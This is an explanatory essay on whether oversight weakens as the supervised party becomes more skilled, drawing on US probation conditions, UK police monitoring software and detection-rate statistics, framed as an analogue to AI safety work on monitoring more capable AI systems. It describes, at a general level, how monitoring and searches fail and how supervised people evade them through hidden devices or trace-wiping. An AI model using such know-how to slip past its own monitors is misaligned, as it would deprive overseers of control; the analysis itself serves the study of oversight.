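# Does oversight become less effective as the supervised party grows more capable?

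## What it would mean for oversight to weaken as capability rises

Oversight means watching another party and stopping it from breaking the rules that apply to it. Courts, probation services and police forces oversee people who have used computers to commit offences, some of whom understand computers far better than the officers who supervise them. A common worry is that oversight fails against these people because officers see less of what a more skilled offender does. Researchers in AI safety have the same worry about AI systems that are more capable than the people and programs checking them, and have begun to test it by experiment. The record on offenders includes no such experiments, but it covers people with strong reasons to hide what they do.

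The overseer is the person, agency or system responsible for watching, and the supervised party is the person or AI system being watched. For offenders, the rule is usually an internet restriction, meaning a court order or condition of release that bans or limits the use of computers or the internet. A breach is any act that violates the restriction, including one that nobody notices. The detection rate is the share of breaches that the overseer discovers. The evasion rate is the share of supervised parties who commit at least one breach that goes undiscovered. The capability gap is how far the supervised party's relevant skill exceeds the overseer's.

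The question is whether the detection rate falls, or the evasion rate rises, as the supervised party becomes more skilled while the overseer stays the same. In practice, the overseer seldom stays the same. The U.S. Courts' *Cybercrime-Related Conditions* describes release conditions that federal probation officers may recommend and judges may impose, all meant to help officers supervise "technically proficient individuals". Skilled people get more oversight because of their skill, so a simple comparison with unskilled people mixes the effect of skill with the effect of added oversight.

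The share of breaches that an overseer catches can differ widely from the share of offenders caught. Suppose an overseer catches each breach with probability *d*, independently of the others. A person who commits *n* breaches gets away with at least one of them with probability 1 − *d*ⁿ, and with all of them with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 25% and the person commits five breaches, at least one almost certainly goes unnoticed (99.9%), but the chance that all five do is only 24%. An overseer who misses most breaches therefore still catches most persistent offenders eventually. Catching an expert once is weak evidence about how often the overseer missed the same expert before.

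An overseer could push the detection rate close to 100% by treating every keystroke as suspicious. But this would also produce false alarms, alerts about activity that was not a breach, and each one takes up an officer's time. A detection rate therefore means little unless we also know roughly how many false alarms there were.

### Skill, access and knowledge of the monitor

"More capable" can mean at least three things, and a case that looks like a victory for skill may be nothing of the kind.

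Capability most obviously means technical skill. McDaniel, in *Managing Sex Offenders in the Digital Age*, a set of training slides by a US probation officer, lists "the knowledge gap" among the reasons why monitoring is fallible, and contrasts the officer's limited technical knowledge with whatever the client is good at. McDaniel advises using an interview and a questionnaire to find out how large the gap is before monitoring begins.

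Offenders need no expertise to get access to other devices or to people willing to help. Smith (2004), in *Trends & issues in crime and criminal justice (Part II)*, a paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, pointed out that confiscating an offender's computer does little when libraries and internet cafés have others. Someone who breaches a restriction on a borrowed machine can evade oversight without superior computer skills. Overseers can also recruit helpers. McDaniel wants spouses, employers and friends to help monitor the offender, and warns that their technical knowledge must also be comparable to the offender's.

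The supervised party may also know what the monitor records, who reads the results and how often. Overseers deliberately disclose some of this. McDaniel recommends a written agreement and an on-screen notice that the machine is monitored, partly to create a "perception of containment" in the client's mind. Officers withhold other details, such as the date of the next inspection. A person with no technical training who has lived under a monitor for two years may know much more about it than a gifted programmer in the first week of supervision.

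The capability gap should include only differences in technical skill. A restriction can also fail because of the supervised party's access or its knowledge of the monitor, and news reports and court files often leave out the details needed to tell which explanation is right.

### Four tools and what they demand of the overseer

Overseers of offenders' computer use rely on bans, filters, monitoring software and device searches, usually in combination. All four depend on the overseer knowing which devices exist. APPA's *Managing the Risks Posed by Offender Computer Use*, an issue paper for American probation and parole officers, therefore begins its five components of computer management with knowing which computers a person has or can access.

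A ban forbids personal use of computers or the internet. The U.S. Courts reserve it for "rare cases" of great risk or of repeated non-compliance with milder conditions, and even then the person may still be allowed to use a workplace computer or a limited-purpose public terminal. A ban generates no alerts because nothing is installed, even though it sounds like the strictest of the tools. An officer learns of a breach by visiting, searching, asking, or hearing from someone else. McDaniel found "minimal (no?) research" on whether bans reduce reoffending.

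A filter may block the sites on a forbidden list or, more strictly, every site that isn't on an approved list. Somebody has to draw up the list, hold the master password and approve exceptions, and McDaniel notes that the settings and even the vocabulary differ between manufacturers. Smith complained that filters miss prohibited content and also block legitimate content that a person might need for a job. Filters also make breaches harder to count. A successful filter prevents a breach and leaves nothing to detect, so a month with no detected breaches may mean that the filter worked or that it missed everything.

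Monitoring software is a program on the person's device that records activity and reports it to a supervisor. The Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole's *Parole Board Begins Pilot Program to Remotely Monitor Sex Offender's Computer Use* (2013) describes a product that watched for certain words and phrases, online and offline, captured an image of the screen, logged every website visited and saved the results on a central server. Somebody must read and understand these records to detect anything. McDaniel tells officers to set aside time, choose their targets carefully, adjust the reports and test the software. Coverage is also limited. According to the U.S. Courts, commonly available products work only on devices that run one of four common operating systems, and their strengths and weaknesses vary by system. Officers may limit a person to two such devices because managing more takes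 too many resources.

Federal officers routinely search monitored devices without notice to check that the monitoring software still works and that nobody has altered the settings. They also search on reasonable suspicion of a violation, usually with approval from a supervisor and the chief probation officer. Smith thought that a thorough inspection required training in computer forensics, which most probation services could not feasibly provide. Agencies can hire someone with the skill instead. Police Professional's *Force using new software app to monitor sex offenders' online behaviour* describes a Nottinghamshire Police team that was responsible for about 1,300 people and gained a civilian IT specialist. Such a hire narrows the capability gap by making the overseers more skilled.

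### Why recorded breaches mislead

An agency's files contain the breaches it found. Leaving false alarms aside,

recorded breaches = breaches × detection rate.

In an invented example, an overseer monitors two groups of 100 people, one unskilled and one skilled. In each group, 40 people breach their restriction once. The overseer detects 75% of the breaches in the unskilled group and 25% in the skilled group.

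| | Unskilled group | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches | 40 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 25% |
| Recorded breaches | 30 | 10 |
| Undiscovered breaches | 10 | 30 |
| Evasion rate | 10% | 30% |

The two groups committed the same number of breaches, but the skilled group evaded detection at three times the rate. The files therefore show 10 breaches for the skilled group and 30 for the other, which makes the skilled group look three times more compliant. The files would be the same if the overseer had caught 75% of breaches in both groups and the skilled group had committed only about 13. Each recorded total is the product of two unknowns, the number of breaches committed and the share caught, and neither can be worked out from the total alone.

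The opposite error is also possible. If the agency assigns the skilled group to a specialist unit that catches 90% of breaches, it will record 36 breaches for that group and 30 for the other, and skilled people will look like the greater risk.

Something close to this has happened in ordinary probation and parole. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reports an experiment with 14 programmes in nine US states and about 2,000 offenders. The researchers randomly assigned people to intensive supervision, with frequent meetings and unannounced drug tests, or to a comparison group that mostly received routine supervision. After a year, 65% of the intensive group had a recorded technical violation (a breach of a condition, such as a missed curfew), against 38% of the comparison group. Arrests differed much less, at 37% and 33%. Random assignment makes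 it unlikely that the closely watched people were already worse behaved. But intensive supervision also imposed more rules, so the 27-point difference reflects both extra breaches and extra detection. Petersilia concluded that officially recorded recidivism "measures enforcement".

The Houston site shows how easy such a figure is to misread. In the intensive group, 81% had technical violations, compared with 33% of the comparison group, but rearrests did not differ significantly. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, lists this as a negative effect of the programme, though an agency that wanted to find more breaches might have counted it as a success.

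In *Parole Violations and Revocations in California*, Grattet, Petersilia and colleagues studied far more people, but without random assignment. They used official records to follow 254,468 parolees through 2003 and 2004, while recognising that "not all (or even most)" violations came to the authorities' attention. The recorded risk of technical violations and minor crimes was two to three times as high for parolees under active supervision as for those who saw an agent twice a year and took no drug tests. The researchers inferred that closer supervision did not seem to deter people. That follows only if violations were detected at about the same rate in both groups, which is hard to believe when only one group faced drug tests. The difference was also smaller for serious crimes, as one would expect if police hear about a robbery whether or not a parole agent is paying attention.

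Economists who study tax evasion have tried to estimate separately how much a taxpayer evades and what fraction of it the examiner finds. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used US audit data from 1982 and 1985 and wrote an equation for each. Feinstein warned that without the detection equation, the data make "some evaders appear honest" and distort comparisons between groups whenever one group gets better auditors. The average examiner detected roughly half of the evasion, but Feinstein urged caution about that figure because data of this kind do not always allow researchers to separate the two equations. A result more directly relevant to overseers is that differences among examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences among taxpayers did.

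Where nobody can estimate the detection rate, analysts have sometimes assumed one. In *The Problem with Assumptions*, Rice Lave, Prescott and Bridges (2021) criticised a model that did this for sexual reoffending. Roughly, the model calculated the actual rate by dividing the observed rate by the chance that someone reports an offence and again by the chance that a report leads to conviction. It used reporting chances of 15%, 35% and 100%, and conviction chances of 25%, 50% and 75%. Depending on the combination, the observed rate is multiplied by between about 1.3 and 27, so an observed 3% could mean an actual rate of anywhere from 4% to 80%. Rice Lave and colleagues also objected that the model gave every offender and every offence the same chances. Kelley (2023), in a webinar on undetected sexual offending, likewise treated the detection rate as something that a person's earlier sanctions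 may change. If a previous conviction can change the detection rate, technical skill may well do so too, and assuming a single rate would hide that change.

A related distortion is the selection effect, which arises when observed cases differ from unobserved ones. In the invented example, half of the people who breached their restrictions were skilled, but only 10 of the 40 who were caught were. Anyone who studied only the caught group would conclude that skill had little to do with breaking restrictions. Press coverage probably has the opposite bias, since a hacker who defeats a court order is more newsworthy than one who obeys it for three years. Everyone under supervision for an online offence has also been caught at least once, so this group excludes anyone skilled enough to have avoided being caught at all.

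### Three rival answers

Smith said that offenders who are good with technology could easily hide what they do from "most probation officers", and McDaniel said that officers "will always be at least one-step behind". If they are right, the same overseer should detect a smaller share of breaches as offenders become more skilled, and the breaches that go unnoticed should be ones that an ordinary user could not have managed.

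The rest of Smith's sentence, however, limits the claim to officers "who have not been fully trained in computer forensics". This leaves room for a different answer, that the design and staffing of oversight matter more than the offender's skill. On this view, breaches by skilled and unskilled people alike go unnoticed because nobody read the alerts or because the officer never learned about a second phone. McDaniel also leans this way, telling officers that monitoring takes work but no advanced computing degree, and warning them not to neglect interviews and home visits in favor of software. The probation experiment and the tax audits lend this answer some support, since in both the amount detected appears to have depended heavily on the overseer. But neither measured the technical skill of the people under scrutiny, so they don't show that skill matters less.

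The remaining possibility is that existing records are not enough to separate the effects of skill from those of staffing. Smith conceded in 2004 that there were too few cases for quantitative research on restriction orders. More cases would not be enough if they all came from the overseers' own files. A researcher also needs a count of breaches that includes those the overseer missed, and some measure of each supervised person's skill. Experimenters who work with AI systems can get the count by planting the breaches themselves. A probation officer can test the monitoring software before relying on it, but this helps only a little because the test doesn't involve a person trying to avoid detection.

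## Supervising technically proficient people on release in the United States

The U.S. Courts' *Overview of Probation and Supervised Release Conditions* (2024) calls the federal courts' conditions for technically proficient people "cybercrime management". Judges attach them to probation, which replaces prison, or to supervised release, the period after a federal prison term when a probation officer enforces the court's conditions.

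Courts do not require people to be technically proficient before imposing cybercrime management conditions on them. Appeals against these conditions often come from people convicted of possessing illegal images of children, which takes no special skill with computers. Being under cybercrime management is therefore weak evidence that someone is an expert.

### What the conditions require

Every cybercrime management case starts with a condition that the person tell the officer about every computer device they own or can use, including laptops, phones, watches, game systems and smart appliances. They must also list their device, internet provider and social media accounts, and report new ones. Financial and medical accounts are exempt unless the judge orders otherwise. The same condition forbids the person to acquire or use another device until the officer approves it. Using an undisclosed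 device is a breach, but the condition doesn't authorise the officer to monitor or inspect anything.

The person may leave a device off the list. Bowker and Gray, federal probation officers in Ohio, wrote in *An Introduction to the Supervision of the Cybersex Offender* (2004) that "nothing" would prevent someone from using an unmonitored computer. They compared this to using drugs or obtaining a gun, which only the fear of discovery stops an offender from doing.

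The officer next configures each approved device and keeps control of its settings. The U.S. Courts expect this to make compliance more likely, circumvention harder, and frequent searches less necessary. A judge can require configured devices without monitoring software, so cybercrime management doesn't always involve watching what a person does.

If the judge orders monitoring, the officer installs software on the approved devices, and the person may have to pay some or all of the cost. The judge can also limit which sites the person visits, or allow only "legitimate and necessary" uses such as work, education, banking and contact with family.

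Officers first search each device for forbidden material and for programs or settings that would interfere with the monitoring. They later search it again without warning, but the courts do not specify how often. The longer the gap between searches, the longer a failure of the monitoring software may go unnoticed.

Officers can relax the two-device limit, but a tighter limit may be struck down on appeal. When a man named McAdam appealed, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld internet monitoring but struck out wording that let the probation office limit him to one device. Both sides had agreed that the wording was an error.

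### Devices that officers cannot monitor

The courts call a device "standard" if officers can monitor it with commonly used and readily available software, and "non-standard" if not. The courts concede that officers cannot monitor non-standard devices "in any practical manner". Separate rules apply to public and workplace devices.

| Device | Can the officer monitor it? | What the officer may do |
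|---|---|---|
| Standard: computers, phones and tablets that run one of four common operating systems | Yes | Configure, monitor and search it; limit the person to two |
| Non-standard: game consoles, voice assistants, smart televisions, computers with less common operating systems | Not in practice | Assess the risk and the need; configure it where possible; otherwise possibly prohibit it |
| Public or limited-purpose: cash machines, kiosks, workplace and job-search computers | No, and the officer cannot configure or search it either | Allow it for its intended purpose; approve work and job-search machines first |

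The line between standard and non-standard devices depends on what monitoring companies sell, so it is the same for a professional programmer as for a novice. Officers who confine a person to standard devices are making up for their own limits, because they don't need to understand an unfamiliar operating system if they can refuse to approve it. However, the courts tell officers not to restrict non-standard devices without justification, so someone under full cybercrime management may lawfully own several internet-connected devices that nobody monitors.

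### From skilled officers to managed devices

In September 2001, *Federal Probation*, the federal courts' journal, published several articles on supervising computer offenders. In *Cyber Crime and the Courts*, Newville (2001) estimated that only "a handful" of officers in the country had enough technical knowledge to begin to deal with the problem, and that fewer still had sought training. Newville, who worked on computer systems for the courts in western Texas, wanted the conditions on monitoring tools to reflect both the defendant's skill and the officer's. Newville also observed that people with minimal skills could defeat many commercial blocking programs, which means an offender could get around those programs without knowing more than the officer.

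Bowker and Thompson, in *Computer Crime in the 21st Century*, came closer to claiming that oversight weakens as capability rises. They thought that monitoring and filtering software worked better on less sophisticated users, and that more knowledgeable offenders were more likely to manipulate it. This was their judgement as working officers, and they gave no count of offenders who had done so. They also worried about the volume of material. They estimated that a 3-gigabyte hard drive held the equivalent of a million pages, which would take 58 days to read without a break at five seconds a page. Keyword searches would shorten the job, but an officer with too much to read can miss a breach that an unskilled person made no effort to hide.

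In the same issue, Kelly took the opposite view in *Supervising the Cyber Criminal*. Kelly, a cybercrime specialist in the Eastern District of New York, argued that supervision "need not be limited" by the officer's computer skill because little of it required advanced knowledge. Officers could rely mostly on home visits, workplace visits and financial records. In one of Kelly's cases, an offender had used stolen identities to open credit accounts online. The officer asked the postal service to record what arrived at the offender's address, and the names on the envelopes revealed the scheme. In another, an offender who owed restitution claimed to be only the manager of an employment agency, but a public register showed that the offender's husband owned the agency's web address.

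These cases show that an officer can catch computer-related misconduct without much technical skill. They don't show how often this happens, because Kelly chose them from successful cases. By Kelly's account, neither offender tried to defeat a technical control. A case that Newville described has the same limits. A tip that a man under supervision might be offending again led an officer in Florida to search his computer, where the officer found a diary the man had written about his new crimes.

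By 2004, Bowker was more confident in monitoring software. With Gray, he recommended combining monitoring with searches as the least restrictive way to control most people convicted of online sexual offences. For "savvy" offenders, they suggested adding a separate recording device as an extra obstacle and polygraph tests as another way to check whether someone had overcome the monitoring. Systems administrators can often get around an employer's monitoring because they run it, so Bowker and Gray proposed barring some offenders from such work.

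Ten years later the courts still had no national policy. The U.S. Courts' *Working Group Seeks Ways to Pull Plug on Cybercrime* (2014) describes a group of 14 officers trying to write one. They were considering a national contract for monitoring services and a new specialist post in each district that wanted one. Jonathan Muller, a member from New Jersey, called computer forensics "a perishable skill" and doubted that every district could afford to maintain it.

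*Supervising Cybercrime Offenders Through Computer-Related Conditions* (Vance, 2015), a guide for judges by a lawyer in the courts' central administration, concentrated on what the law permits. It summarised which bans and restrictions judges had upheld or rejected, and how they had assessed filtering and monitoring. Dissent (2015), a pseudonymous blogger, posted the part that sets out the legal tests. A condition must be reasonably related to certain factors, which include the offence, the defendant's history and the protection of the public, but not the officer's technical ability. On supervised release, it must also involve "no greater deprivation of liberty than is reasonably necessary".

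The current text dates from July 2024 and relies more on managing devices than on expert officers. Newville hoped to train staff to cope with whatever a defendant used, but officers can now insist on devices that existing software can handle. They can also hire outside experts. In 2004 no company made monitoring software specifically for probation officers, but by 2016 officers in western New York were using a monitoring firm staffed by former law enforcement officials. Districts still write their own rules within the national framework, as the District of Kansas did in *Standing Order No. 24-02* (2024). None of this shows whether officers now catch a larger share of breaches by skilled people than they did in 2001.

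### Replacing monitoring with a ban

Kathleen Horvatits, a senior probation officer in western New York and a member of the 2014 working group, predicted cases where "someone's knowledge of technology surpasses our ability to monitor them". Officers might then have to persuade a judge to ban the person from using a computer.

There is a reasonable case for a total ban on computers. Monitoring works only if somebody can recognise a breach in what the software records, and a skilled person may leave records that look innocent. Under a total ban, any computer in the person's possession is proof of a breach, which an officer with little technical expertise can recognise.

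But the officer still has to find the computer. In an invented example, software on a monitored laptop catches 60% of an ordinary user's illegal downloads but only 10% of an expert's. Home visits and other checks catch 30% of downloads on a hidden device, whoever owns it. If a ban pushed all the downloads onto hidden devices, the detection rate would rise from 10% to 30% for the expert and fall from 60% to 30% for the ordinary user. If those checks caught only 5%, the ban would lower the detection rate for both.

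Horvatits's argument therefore holds only if experts are better at defeating software than at hiding a device, and officers are fairly good at finding hidden devices. Bowker and Gray's "nothing" gives little reason to assume that officers are. A ban might still reduce illegal downloads by making them more trouble, but the detection rate wouldn't reflect that benefit. A ban would also leave the officer with less information, since Bowker and Gray used monitoring reports partly to judge whether a person might be active on another machine.

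Another weakness of the ban that the courts now offer is that it covers only personal use of standard devices. Non-standard, workplace and public machines need separate conditions. Without those conditions, a supervised person would lose the devices that officers can monitor but could still use machines that officers can't.

Courts have two grounds for a ban, great risk and repeated non-compliance, and neither refers to skill. If skilled people's violations are detected less often, the most skilled will have the cleanest records and be the least likely to face a ban for non-compliance. Officers could still request a ban based on risk, but they would have to persuade a judge that the person's skill made serious harm more likely.

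The law makes long computer bans difficult. In 2020, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an absolute ten-year ban on computers and the internet, according to Criminal Legal News. The ban would have begun only after 13.5 more years in prison, by which time the court expected computers to be even more necessary. In October 2025, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Bycroft* (2025), the Tenth Circuit faulted a trial judge for failing to explain a lifetime condition that prohibited a man from using any internet-connected computer without his probation officer's written approval.

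McKay (2003), in *Guardrails on the Information Superhighway*, defended internet bans for some sex offenders on grounds unrelated to their technical skill. McKay argued that filters did nothing about chat rooms or email attachments, and that courts exaggerated the hardship of a ban because almost everything done online could also be done offline. The hardship argument is much less convincing now, though McKay limited it to the period before the internet offered unique opportunities. McKay's point that supervision agencies had little funding, and that examining computers used up much of it, has held up better. McKay thought it somewhat improper for judges to consider this, but unavoidable in practice.

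McKay also cited Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, who warned that if judges could not control a dangerous person's internet access at all, they would have little alternative but to impose a longer prison term. For someone whom officers really cannot monitor, the realistic alternative to an internet ban may be more time in prison.

### Past concealment as a reason to monitor

Horvatits treated superior skill as a reason to give up on monitoring, but a case from the same district supports the opposite conclusion. Brian Browder pleaded guilty in 2010 to possessing child pornography and served a prison sentence followed by ten years of supervised release. Investigators had found 462 images on his computer, along with encryption and a file-wiping program.

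In March 2016, Browder brought a laptop to the probation office so that his officer could install monitoring software. The agreement allowed the software to record everything he did, including each keystroke. He objected that this was too broad and was particularly concerned about files for a legal challenge to his conviction. He refused to leave the laptop and wouldn't say what he intended to do with it. Officers searched his home and found storage devices but no computer. The trial judge ruled that he had violated the monitoring condition, sentenced him to time served and reinstated the same terms.

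Judge José Cabranes (2017) upheld that ruling for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Browder*. He found the monitoring reasonably related to an offence that Browder had committed over the internet, and reasonably necessary to deter him and protect the public. To support the need for such extensive monitoring, Cabranes cited evidence that Browder had used software "that could conceal or erase illicit images".

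This makes technical sense because an officer who searches a device sees only what remains on it, and Newville warned in 2001 that some programs delete or encrypt those traces. Monitoring software records activity as it happens. Bowker and Gray thought it could overcome some of the problems caused by encryption, because it can record what a person is hiding before it disappears. Someone skilled at removing traces may therefore be a better candidate for monitoring than for searches alone, but this reasoning does not apply to someone who can defeat the monitoring software.

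The opinion is a limited precedent because the court reviewed the condition deferentially and Browder had not argued that the trial judge gave the probation office too much power. Cabranes also told the trial judge to restate the monitoring terms more specifically. The court upheld the monitoring partly because the probation officer would see so little of Browder's activity. A private company, which Cabranes calls Remote.com (probably the monitoring firm RemoteCOM), would review the activity and alert the probation office only to "contraband". This protected Browder's legal papers, but it also made the detection rate depend on the company's staff and software. Cabranes noted that it was unclear what constraints, if any, applied to the company.

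Browder's breach is not evidence that technical skill defeats oversight. He had concealed files before his conviction, but under supervision he refused openly, before anyone had installed the software, and he did so in front of his officer, who knew of the breach immediately. She did not recover the laptop in that search, but keeping a laptop out of a house takes no computer skill.

### No rates for monitored devices

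The courts' 2024 guidance gives no rates of evasion, detection or revocation (a judge ending someone's release) for people with monitored devices. Kelly, Bowker and Gray, and the 2014 article on the working group give none either. The number of people concerned has also been hard to establish. Newville complained in 2001 that the courts had no organised way to count computer-related cases, and the U.S. Courts still found them difficult to estimate in 2014, because a computer can play a part in almost any crime.

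A revocation rate alone would be weak evidence of how well supervision works, because it would omit undiscovered breaches and include people who openly refused monitoring, as Browder did.

Courts could estimate the monitoring software's detection rate, because officers already search the devices it monitors. They could count how many of the breaches found in unannounced searches the software had already flagged. If searches found 20 breaches and the software had flagged 12 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 60%. This assumes that the breaches found in searches are typical of all breaches. A person who hides activity well may evade both the software and the search, so the estimate would probably be too high for the technically proficient people the conditions are meant to control.

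## Police monitoring software on sex offenders' devices in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, police supervise people convicted of sexual offences, often for years after any prison sentence ends. Registered sex offenders must give the police their name, address and other details for at least two years, and some must do so indefinitely. A court can also impose a Sexual Harm Prevention Order, a civil order that forbids specified conduct, such as deleting a device's browsing history. Police visit offenders at home, inspect their devices if an order or the offender permits it, and in many areas install monitoring software.

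*One of the tools in the toolbox*, Lilley's 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Bedfordshire, describes software that works much like the Pennsylvania parole board's. It runs constantly in the background and, when it detects a violation, sends a screenshot to a server for remote review. Police Professional reported that Nottinghamshire officers installed such software on computers, phones and tablets. It looked for words, images and behaviour that would break an order, such as sexualised chat on an internet forum.

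If the software captures the screen only when it detects a violation, the number of images stays manageable, but there is no image of any violation it misses. Recording every keystroke, as Brian Browder's monitoring agreement allowed, preserves more evidence but gives reviewers far more to read.

An order may require a person to have monitoring software, normally at their own expense, or may let the police install it, according to Essex Police's *Registered Sex Offenders Statistics* (2021), a set of replies to freedom-of-information requests. The order is also likely to forbid the person from removing, bypassing or interfering with the software. According to Dorset Police (2025), the Probation Service may also ask for the software if someone's prison release conditions allow it, and a person with no order or conditions can volunteer to have it.

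The monitored group includes both people under court restrictions and people who asked to be monitored. Volunteers may well commit fewer breaches than average, while those the police consider most dangerous may commit more, so comparing monitored people with everyone else on the register would show little about how well the software works.

### An early trial and officers' opinions

Surrey Police tested monitoring software in a six-month pilot whose results appeared in 2010. The software searched computers for particular words and phrases, and six officers supervised the participants. The supplier, Securus Software, helped make the pilot possible. The researchers thought the software could help detect inappropriate behaviour and identify positive uses of a computer. They presented it as an addition to existing supervision, not a replacement.

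The researchers also distinguished between detected violations that were relevant to an offender's risk and those that were not. Even when an alert is not a false alarm, the breach it reports may have little bearing on the danger the offender poses. Sorting alerts this way shows how many deserve an officer's attention, but not which violations the software missed.

*The Role of Technology in Managing People Who Have Been Convicted* (2017), an article in *Child Abuse Review*, examined the tools then used in England and Wales to manage people convicted of viewing child abuse images. It concluded that nobody had yet proved whether any of them worked, and warned officers not to rely on them too much.

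Lilley interviewed 47 police officers from 40 forces about monitoring software. At the time, 17 of the UK's 45 forces used it, so at least 23 of the forces in the study did not. Officers from those forces could explain why a force might hesitate, but many had probably never worked with the software. Lilley concluded that the software had a range of potential benefits but also significant drawbacks, and that there was a lack of evidence about how and when to use it. Officers faced legal ambiguities and needed more guidance on almost every aspect of its use. Forces also needed to be clearer about what they wanted the software to achieve and how they would measure it.

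Interviewing officers is a good way to find out whether they consider the software useful, but not how often offenders evade it, because officers don't know about the breaches they missed.

### The spread of the software

The number of police forces using monitoring software has at least doubled since Lilley's research, if its main supplier's figures are right. Smoothwall's *Offender Monitoring for UK Police Forces*, a sales page for its product eSafe, claims that 37 of 44 forces use eSafe and that it monitors more than 7,500 registered sex offenders. Lilley counted forces that used any monitoring software, whereas Smoothwall counts only its own customers, so the total may be higher. Other firms sell similar products, including Future Digital, whose software was described by the technology news site DIGIT.

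Some evidence from the police supports this. In June 2025, Humberside signed a contract worth £24,000 before tax for about nine months of eSafe. The Police and Crime Commissioner for Humberside's *eSafe Registered Sex Offender Monitoring Software Licence* (2025), the public notice of that contract, states that most UK forces use the software to manage their highest-risk offenders, though Humberside may have taken that statement from the supplier. According to the notice, each licence covers one device, so a count of licences would overstate the number of people monitored, but Smoothwall presents its 7,500 as people.

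Even if eSafe monitors 7,500 people, that is only about 9% of the registered sex offenders counted across the UK. England and Wales had 73,047 in the year to March 2025, according to *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, an April 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The Scottish Government counted another 5,280 living in the community that March, and the Police Service of Northern Ireland (2025) reported 2,239 in November, including those in custody. For most of the others, detection depends on visits, device inspections, tips and separate investigations.

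The software itself is cheap. Leicestershire Police (2020) disclosed a three-year deal covering 50 offenders for £9,000, or £60 per person per year. At the £25 an hour that police forces use to cost freedom-of-information requests, an officer who spent two and a half hours a year on one person's alerts would cost more than that person's licence. The inspector in charge of Nottinghamshire's team expected the software to create "considerable extra work".

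### Officers' time and training

Smoothwall says that each offender manager, the officer responsible for a group of registered offenders, supervises 80 to 100 people. HMICFRS found that in some forces one supervisor could be responsible for 500. The number of registered sex offenders in England and Wales has grown by 48% in ten years, and the inspectorate judged that staffing had not kept up with demand.

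Heavy caseloads can leave an order unenforced. Since 2017, police forces have been able to move low-risk people into "reactive management", in which officers respond to new intelligence instead of making routine checks. People under a Sexual Harm Prevention Order or a similar order shouldn't qualify, because the police are supposed to check regularly that they are complying. Some forces moved people into reactive management even though not all the criteria were met. Most of those people were still under such orders, which they could breach without any technical skill because officers weren't routinely checking.

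Many officers also lacked the skill to inspect a device properly. In one force, offender managers examined devices by hand with no digital training and relied on each other for advice. HMICFRS concluded that the force could not be confident that they did this properly or noticed information that might change their assessment of a person's risk. The force addressed the problem after inspectors pointed it out. In another force, officers doubted that they could recognise evidence of a breach. Its digital specialists had their own offenders to supervise, and some teams were too far away to get their help.

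If officers can't recognise a breach on an ordinary phone, even an offender with average computer skills may be more skilled than they are. Training can narrow that gap. Thames Valley Police designed a course to give its officers the confidence to review devices, and the College of Policing, which sets national standards, was considering it for other forces. But HMICFRS found no national digital course for officers who manage sex offenders. It also called for national guidance on when and how to examine devices, five years after Lilley reported that officers needed more guidance on monitoring software.

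The inspectorate relied on selected examples and its inspections of police forces. It found poor training and heavy workloads, and gave plausible reasons why these would cause officers to miss breaches. It didn't measure how many breaches officers missed or compare skilled offenders with unskilled ones.

### Devices the police don't know about

Undeclared devices are a problem in the UK too, because the police depend on offenders to report new devices, usually within three days according to Dorset Police. Finding the offenders themselves is a much smaller problem. In September 2021, Essex Police were looking for 10 of the 2,183 registered sex offenders they were responsible for, or about 0.5%.

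The best British evidence on undeclared devices comes from polygraph tests. South Yorkshire Police have two full-time polygraph officers, who test registered sex offenders who volunteer or must take a test as a condition of a police caution. According to HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, those tested have disclosed undeclared devices, contact with children, and relationships they had hidden from the police. These disclosures led to many investigations for breaches of Sexual Harm Prevention Orders, and to convictions. The inspectorate thought the police would probably not have discovered the offending otherwise.

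Scientists have long disputed how accurately polygraphs detect lies, but that matters less here because investigators could check what people admitted. The larger weakness is that HMICFRS does not report the number of tests or disclosures, and it presents South Yorkshire as an example of good practice. The tests therefore show that some breaches had escaped ordinary supervision, but not how many, and they miss anyone who discloses nothing and passes.

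None of the disclosures HMICFRS lists involved defeating monitoring software, although it gives only examples. On this limited evidence, breaches seem to go undiscovered more often because offenders have access to other devices than because they have technical ability.

### What prosecutions can show

Smoothwall claims to provide 20 to 30 "evidential statements" a month to support prosecutions. That is 240 to 360 a year, or three to five for every 100 people it monitors. These statements may involve fewer people, because several could concern one person. Detected breaches could outnumber statements. In Nottinghamshire, for example, officers might bring a new charge only if the breaches were serious enough.

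Like any count of recorded breaches, these figures don't show the detection rate. Monitoring software catches a breach only if the person commits it on a monitored device, the software flags it, and somebody recognises the flag as a breach. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of all breaches that the software helps the police detect. The figures below are invented.

| | Breaches on a monitored device | Of those, flagged by software | Of those, recognised by staff | Share of all breaches detected |
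|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Person learns to avoid being flagged | 60% | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| Person uses a second phone more often | 30% | 80% | 90% | 22% |
| Staff have too many alerts to read | 60% | 80% | 45% | 22% |

Greater skill, a second phone and overworked staff each cut the detection rate in half. If the number of breaches stayed the same, each would also cut prosecutions in half, so no one could tell from prosecution figures alone whether offenders had become more skilled.

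Rising figures are just as hard to interpret. In Scotland, the number of registered sex offenders reported or charged for breaking notification rules, such as the duty to give the police a current address, rose 23%, from 390 in 2024 to 479 in 2025. The number of registered sex offenders living in the community grew by only 7%. The increase in reports and charges could mean that more people broke the rules or that the police became better at catching them.

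British police could check the software against breaches they discovered by other means, as US courts could with device searches. *Gwynedd man jailed for breaching Sexual Harm Prevention Order* (Cambrian News, 2026) reports one such discovery. In September 2023, a man who had been under an order since 2018 used an online chat to contact an undercover police officer he believed was a 12-year-old girl. A court later jailed him for nearly four years.

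Police could also run this check on a larger scale. The National Crime Agency sent forces 20,704 referrals about online child sexual abuse in 2024, up from 12,469 in 2023. Forces could identify the suspects in these referrals who already had monitoring software on their devices and count how many the software had flagged. They would also need to record whether each offence took place on a monitored device, to separate failures of the software from the use of undeclared devices. As with the US searches, the resulting estimate of how often the software catches offenders would probably be too high for the most skilled ones.

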